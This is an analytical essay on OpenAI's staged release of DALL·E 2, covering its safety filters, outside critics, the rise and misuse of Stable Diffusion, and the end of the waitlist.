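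OpenAI disclosed more a year later in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which described an early trial with a small number of users. Among more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures, or less than 2.6%. Some appeared even though the user had not named anyone, for example in response to "a famous pop-star". OpenAI therefore added more names to its blocked terms, had ChatGPT refuse more requests and built a classifier to catch public figures in finished images.

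OpenAI then compared the launch version with the early one. With 500 artificial prompts asking for public figures, the early version had produced them in 2.5% of images, and the launch version produced none. With 500 prompts from the trial that had seemed especially likely to yield public figures, about 0.7% still did. OpenAI also published error rates for its filter against sexual images. On images from the trial, the share of sexual images it caught rose from 73.5% to 93.9%. On another test set, the share of harmless images it wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

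These results follow a problem from users' requests to a fix and then to a measured improvement. OpenAI's 2022 posts never did this for any lesson from DALL·E 2's users. The system card still set no threshold for release. But according to the card, earlier work on DALL·E 2 informed the list of blocked terms, so some of what OpenAI learned in 2022 carried over to the next system.

OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that it had seen no evidence over the previous year of large-scale misuse of DALL·E 2 for misinformation or disinformation. This is only mildly reassuring, because the company was still developing monitoring to flag realistic images for review and could have missed pictures that looked harmless until someone gave them a false caption.

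## How did outsiders judge the staged release?

Some outsiders thought OpenAI had released DALL·E 2 too soon, while others thought the company was keeping too much control over it. The critics who thought most highly of OpenAI's safeguards were also among the harshest, because by the time they wrote, anyone could download a similar system with hardly any safeguards.

### Was April too early?

WIRED spoke to about half of the red team during the preview, and some of them thought DALL·E 2 should not generate faces at all. That would have gone further than choosing users carefully, because a system that can't generate faces is a poor tool for humiliating an acquaintance or faking a politician's misdeeds, whoever is using it. OpenAI instead loosened its rules on faces between June and September.

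With hindsight, a ban on faces would probably have prevented more stereotyping than abuse. Nobody is known to have used DALL·E 2 to make fake intimate pictures on a large scale, but Luccioni and colleagues later found that its portraits of workers were less diverse than its rivals' portraits. The ban would also have limited users considerably, since many of the uses they asked for involved people.

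Vox called OpenAI's limited start a positive step, but its reporter questioned launching a system with known biases. Some experts wanted developers to wait until research on AI ethics had caught up. Brundage defended going ahead, arguing that real use turns up problems nobody could predict.

Brundage's argument is a good one for finding unknown problems, but OpenAI already knew about the bias. Later events mostly support Vox on bias. OpenAI could have tried the July fix, which added words to users' prompts, without any outside users, and researchers were still measuring strong bias in 2023. Brundage's argument is stronger for the rules on faces, where users showed OpenAI benefits it might not have thought of.

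Brundage also told Vox that some researchers were keen to release DALL·E 2 because others were catching up. This weakens the safety case a little, since a company that only wanted to learn from users could wait a few months without worrying about being first. But he was describing the mood of some researchers, not how OpenAI's managers chose the date.

Vox treated the remark as evidence of the whole industry's incentives. It cited researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, who had proposed turning voluntary good practice into standards and laws. They had also proposed giving public computing power to academics, because academics have less commercial reason to hurry. Canada already had such a computing programme, but the industry had no common standards for measuring and reducing a model's risks. If OpenAI had waited, nothing would have obliged other developers to wait too, so the benefit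 of the delay would have depended on what they did.

### Was it too closed?

Other critics thought OpenAI should have shared more. In a November 2022 interview on Weights & Biases' podcast, Emad Mostaque, founder of the London company Stability AI, asked whether private companies should run the tools that let anyone be creative, and answered "Probably not." He had an obvious interest in this view, since his own private company was selling an open alternative to OpenAI's models.

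Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, made the argument more carefully in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers also keeps the power to decide what people may make with it. Solaiman pointed out that filters involve value judgements that differ between cultures, and that software may not be able to tell sexual images from ordinary nudity. Outside researchers can do little more than type in requests and look at the results.

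Both problems arose with DALL·E 2. Its filters blocked Grimm's request for an image of a crucified pope, and OpenAI refused to let New Scientist run tests. OpenAI addressed the complaint that only a favoured few had access by inviting a million people in July. Ending the waitlist did not help researchers who wanted to examine the model itself.

In return, OpenAI could still enforce its rules. Solaiman accepts that this is harder once people can download a model. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, soon let the public compare the two approaches. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing".

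### Did DALL·E 2 lead to Stable Diffusion?

In late 2022, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that OpenAI's precautions had failed, even though they seemed "very successful" at stopping people from using DALL·E 2 to make offensive content. The researchers listed ten precautions, including filtered training data and bans for persistent offenders.

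Their evidence was thin, consisting of Reddit posts by people who had tried and failed to make pornography with prompts like "transparent swimsuit", and had often been banned. People who succeed have less reason to post about it. Still, their judgement fits the later evidence about DALL·E 2 itself.

Casper and colleagues thought OpenAI's failure was to show that such a system was possible and publish many details of how it worked. This made it easier for others to raise money for imitations and to build them without the same protections. They thought a developer's safeguards are only as strong as the "weakest access link", so publishing how a system works undoes any restriction on who may use it.

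Stable Diffusion was their main example. Stability AI planned to give the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, to approved researchers before a public release on 22 August 2022, but somebody leaked them a few days early. The model came with a filter for sexual images, which users could switch off. They could also use a technique called DreamBooth to train the model to depict a particular person from three to five photographs. Reddit soon banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography under its rules on intimate images shared without consent, less than five months after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2.

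One of their charges against OpenAI is overstated. They wrote that the April risk document barely mentioned imitators, apart from a line about speeding up good and bad uses of image generation. But OpenAI also admitted in the document, in a passage quoted by Vox, that the preview could lead others to invest in similar technology. The admission does little to help OpenAI's case, because it means the company had foreseen the problem.

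#### Where the method came from

The main method behind Stable Diffusion is older than DALL·E 2. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues published it, along with their code, in December 2021 in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Earlier diffusion models removed noise from the pixels of an image, and training a powerful one could take hundreds of days of graphics processor time. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues instead trained a network to compress and restore images, ran diffusion on the much smaller compressed version, and expanded only the result. They also added "cross-attention" layers, which let a text description guide the model as it removes the noise.

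Stable Diffusion was hard to contain because people could run it on their own computers. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the model needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card and made an image in a few seconds. A model that could run only in a data centre would have spread much less, even with public weights.

Patrick Esser, who co-wrote the 2021 paper and helped develop Stable Diffusion, told his employer, Runway, that Stable Diffusion was "really the same model" with small changes and more computing power. Björn Ommer, the professor who led the research, said that Stability AI had not known about the method when his group created it and had "jumped on this wagon only later on". PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) quotes him from a Forbes article that accused Mostaque of exaggerating Stability AI's role. Mostaque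 replied that the company had repeatedly described itself as one collaborator among several.

Stable Diffusion did use an OpenAI model, CLIP, to interpret the user's text. OpenAI had already released CLIP publicly, and Mostaque told the TWIML AI Podcast (2022) that its appearance in January 2021 had started the whole wave of image generators. In its model card, CompVis, Ommer's research group, credits the idea of using a ready-made text model in this way to the paper on Imagen, an image generator from Google. OpenAI's clearest technical contribution to Stable Diffusion was therefore a model that was already public, and limiting access to DALL·E 2 could not have stopped others from using it.

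DALL·E 2 may still have had some influence on Stability AI's model. The company's announcement credits "insights" from DALL·E 2, Imagen and "many others". Casper and colleagues made a much stronger claim, that the company had confirmed DALL·E 2 as a principal inspiration. Stability AI wrote in August that it had trained the model over the previous month, so the big training run came after OpenAI had shown publicly what DALL·E 2 could do. Mostaque told Weights & Biases that he had already been funding open-source AI art but had not expected results this good until at least 2023. His surprise fits either explanation, because the method could have improved, or the funding could have grown, faster than he expected.

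#### Where the money came from

OpenAI had warned about investment, and the link is easier to see here. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) reports that Stability AI pitched itself to investors in August 2022 as the "only competitor" to image generators like DALL·E 2. The company had recently been worth $100 million and was behind on its computing bills. On 19 September it closed a $101 million deal at a $1 billion valuation.

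DALL·E 2 evidently helped Mostaque explain to investors what his company was worth. But their money arrived about four weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release, so it could only have helped with later versions.

The investors also liked that Stability AI was open. A member of the investment team at Coatue, the New York hedge fund that co-led the deal, wrote to Mostaque that he was surprised how few developers of large AI models were truly open-source. OpenAI restricted DALL·E 2 to reduce harm, but doing so also left room in the market for an unrestricted competitor and made that competitor more attractive. Nobody has shown how large this effect was, and Stability AI would have had a popular product anyway.

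The case for calling Stable Diffusion a copy of DALL·E 2 is weak. Researchers in Germany had the method first, and Google's Imagen paper would have shown within weeks anyway that large text-to-image models worked well. DALL·E 2 probably brought in money and attention sooner, perhaps by months. Casper and colleagues have a stronger case about publication. Google let no outsiders use Imagen, but one of Imagen's ideas still ended up in Stable Diffusion because Google had published a paper about the model.

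#### The replies to Casper and colleagues

The first person to comment on the post argued that if OpenAI didn't build such a system, somebody else would, and that stopping everyone would mean policing the open internet. Casper and colleagues had partly conceded this in the post. They thought generators of offensive images were probably inevitable but "not this soon", and that any delay gave regulators and safety researchers time to prepare. The history of latent diffusion suggests the commenter was right that such a system would appear, but it doesn't show how much later it would have come without DALL·E 2. Even a year's delay might have helped the people whose faces ended up in fake pornography.

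Commenters also disputed the post's claim that image generators offered little social benefit beyond entertainment. One compared it to dismissing film in the 1910s because of propaganda. Another pointed out that society does not restrict cameras even though people use them for sex crimes. The first commenter also complained that the post did not give the number of victims. Casper and colleagues replied by citing a 2019 study that found about 15,000 deepfakes online, but the study predated these image generators, so it can't show how much harm they added.

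A third suggestion was to regulate uses of the technology, much as countries regulate uses of gene editing while allowing the research, and to make creating deepfake pornography a crime. Casper and colleagues were open to this but thought developers lacked the technical means to enforce such limits and should delay more powerful systems until they had them. A law of this kind has an advantage over a waitlist because it applies to users of every image generator, while OpenAI's content policy bound only its own customers.

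### Did competition end the waitlist?

When OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to everyone on 28 September, VentureBeat discussed the news alongside DALL·E 2's rivals, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Even before Stable Diffusion's public release, it had more than 10,000 testers, who according to Stability AI made 1.7 million images a day, not far below DALL·E's daily total in late September.

This makes a commercial motive plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove one. For example, OpenAI began letting users upload faces again on 19 September, the same day that Stability AI closed its investment deal. Stability AI did not announce the deal until 17 October, and there is no reason to think the two events were connected.

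OpenAI had also planned to open up well before Stable Diffusion existed, since Altman hoped in April for a product that summer. The best evidence that competition mattered is Brundage's remark to Vox, but he was talking about the April launch. The only explanation for the September opening is OpenAI's own, that its safety systems had improved.

Competition could have affected the decision for safety as well as commercial reasons. A waitlist prevents harm only if the people on it can't easily do the same thing elsewhere. After 22 August, someone who wanted to make abusive images had little reason to wait for DALL·E 2, with its filters and monitoring, because Stable Diffusion was free and could run on a home computer. The people still waiting mostly had harmless plans, so the list was preventing less harm while still delaying them. OpenAI did not make this argument in its September announcement,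 though it was stronger than the one OpenAI gave, which relied on an improvement nobody could check.

### Was it really a staged release?

Solaiman sorts generative AI systems into six levels of access, according to how their developers first released them.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing beyond reading what the developer publishes | Google's Imagen |
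| Gradual or staged | More over time, as the developer releases the system in steps | GPT-2, Stable Diffusion |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's website or app | DALL·E 2, Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, sometimes with more control | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run the model themselves, without getting every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Get everything, including the training data | BLOOM, GPT-J |

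*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* classifies DALL·E 2 as hosted access that later moved to an API, not as a staged release, even though OpenAI took almost six months to open it to the public. The paper does classify Stable Diffusion as a staged release, although the model's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first let people use a hosted version.

The scheme mainly describes what people can do with a system. For DALL·E 2, this changed little before November, while the number of people who could use it grew. Solaiman treats who gets access as a separate choice, between "gated" access for selected people and public access. In these terms, OpenAI moved from gated hosting to public hosting and then to an API. This describes the release more exactly than "staged" does, and it explains why OpenAI, unlike Stability AI, could still reverse its decisions at any point.

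Solaiman also writes that substantial research on a system's effects on society usually takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. The research preview lasted 15 weeks, which is within her range but near the short end for studying something like the effect on illustrators' work.

### Did OpenAI keep the practice?

OpenAI still describes its approach as iterative deployment, but its account of how that approach began is disputed. In a 2025 statement on safety, the company attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an earlier expectation that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected that GPT-2 was itself an early case of iterative deployment, since the company had released it gradually and shared lessons at each step. He worried that OpenAI was implying that caution is justified only by overwhelming evidence of danger.

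The record from 2019 supports Brundage. The disagreement matters for DALL·E 2 because its release combined a very cautious start with a plan to learn from use. If caution was a mistake that OpenAI has outgrown, then the 400-person preview was also a mistake. In Brundage's view, starting small is a large part of what makes the approach safe.

OpenAI has continued to limit some launches. It opened Sora 2, its video generator, by invitation only in September 2025. An invitation system slows growth, but it doesn't require the company to choose people it trusts. That selection was central to the DALL·E 2 preview.

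In June 2026 OpenAI released its language model GPT-5.6 in a limited preview at the request of the US government. In 2022 a red team invited by OpenAI had recommended releasing DALL·E 2 to trusted users first, and the company was free to ignore that recommendation.
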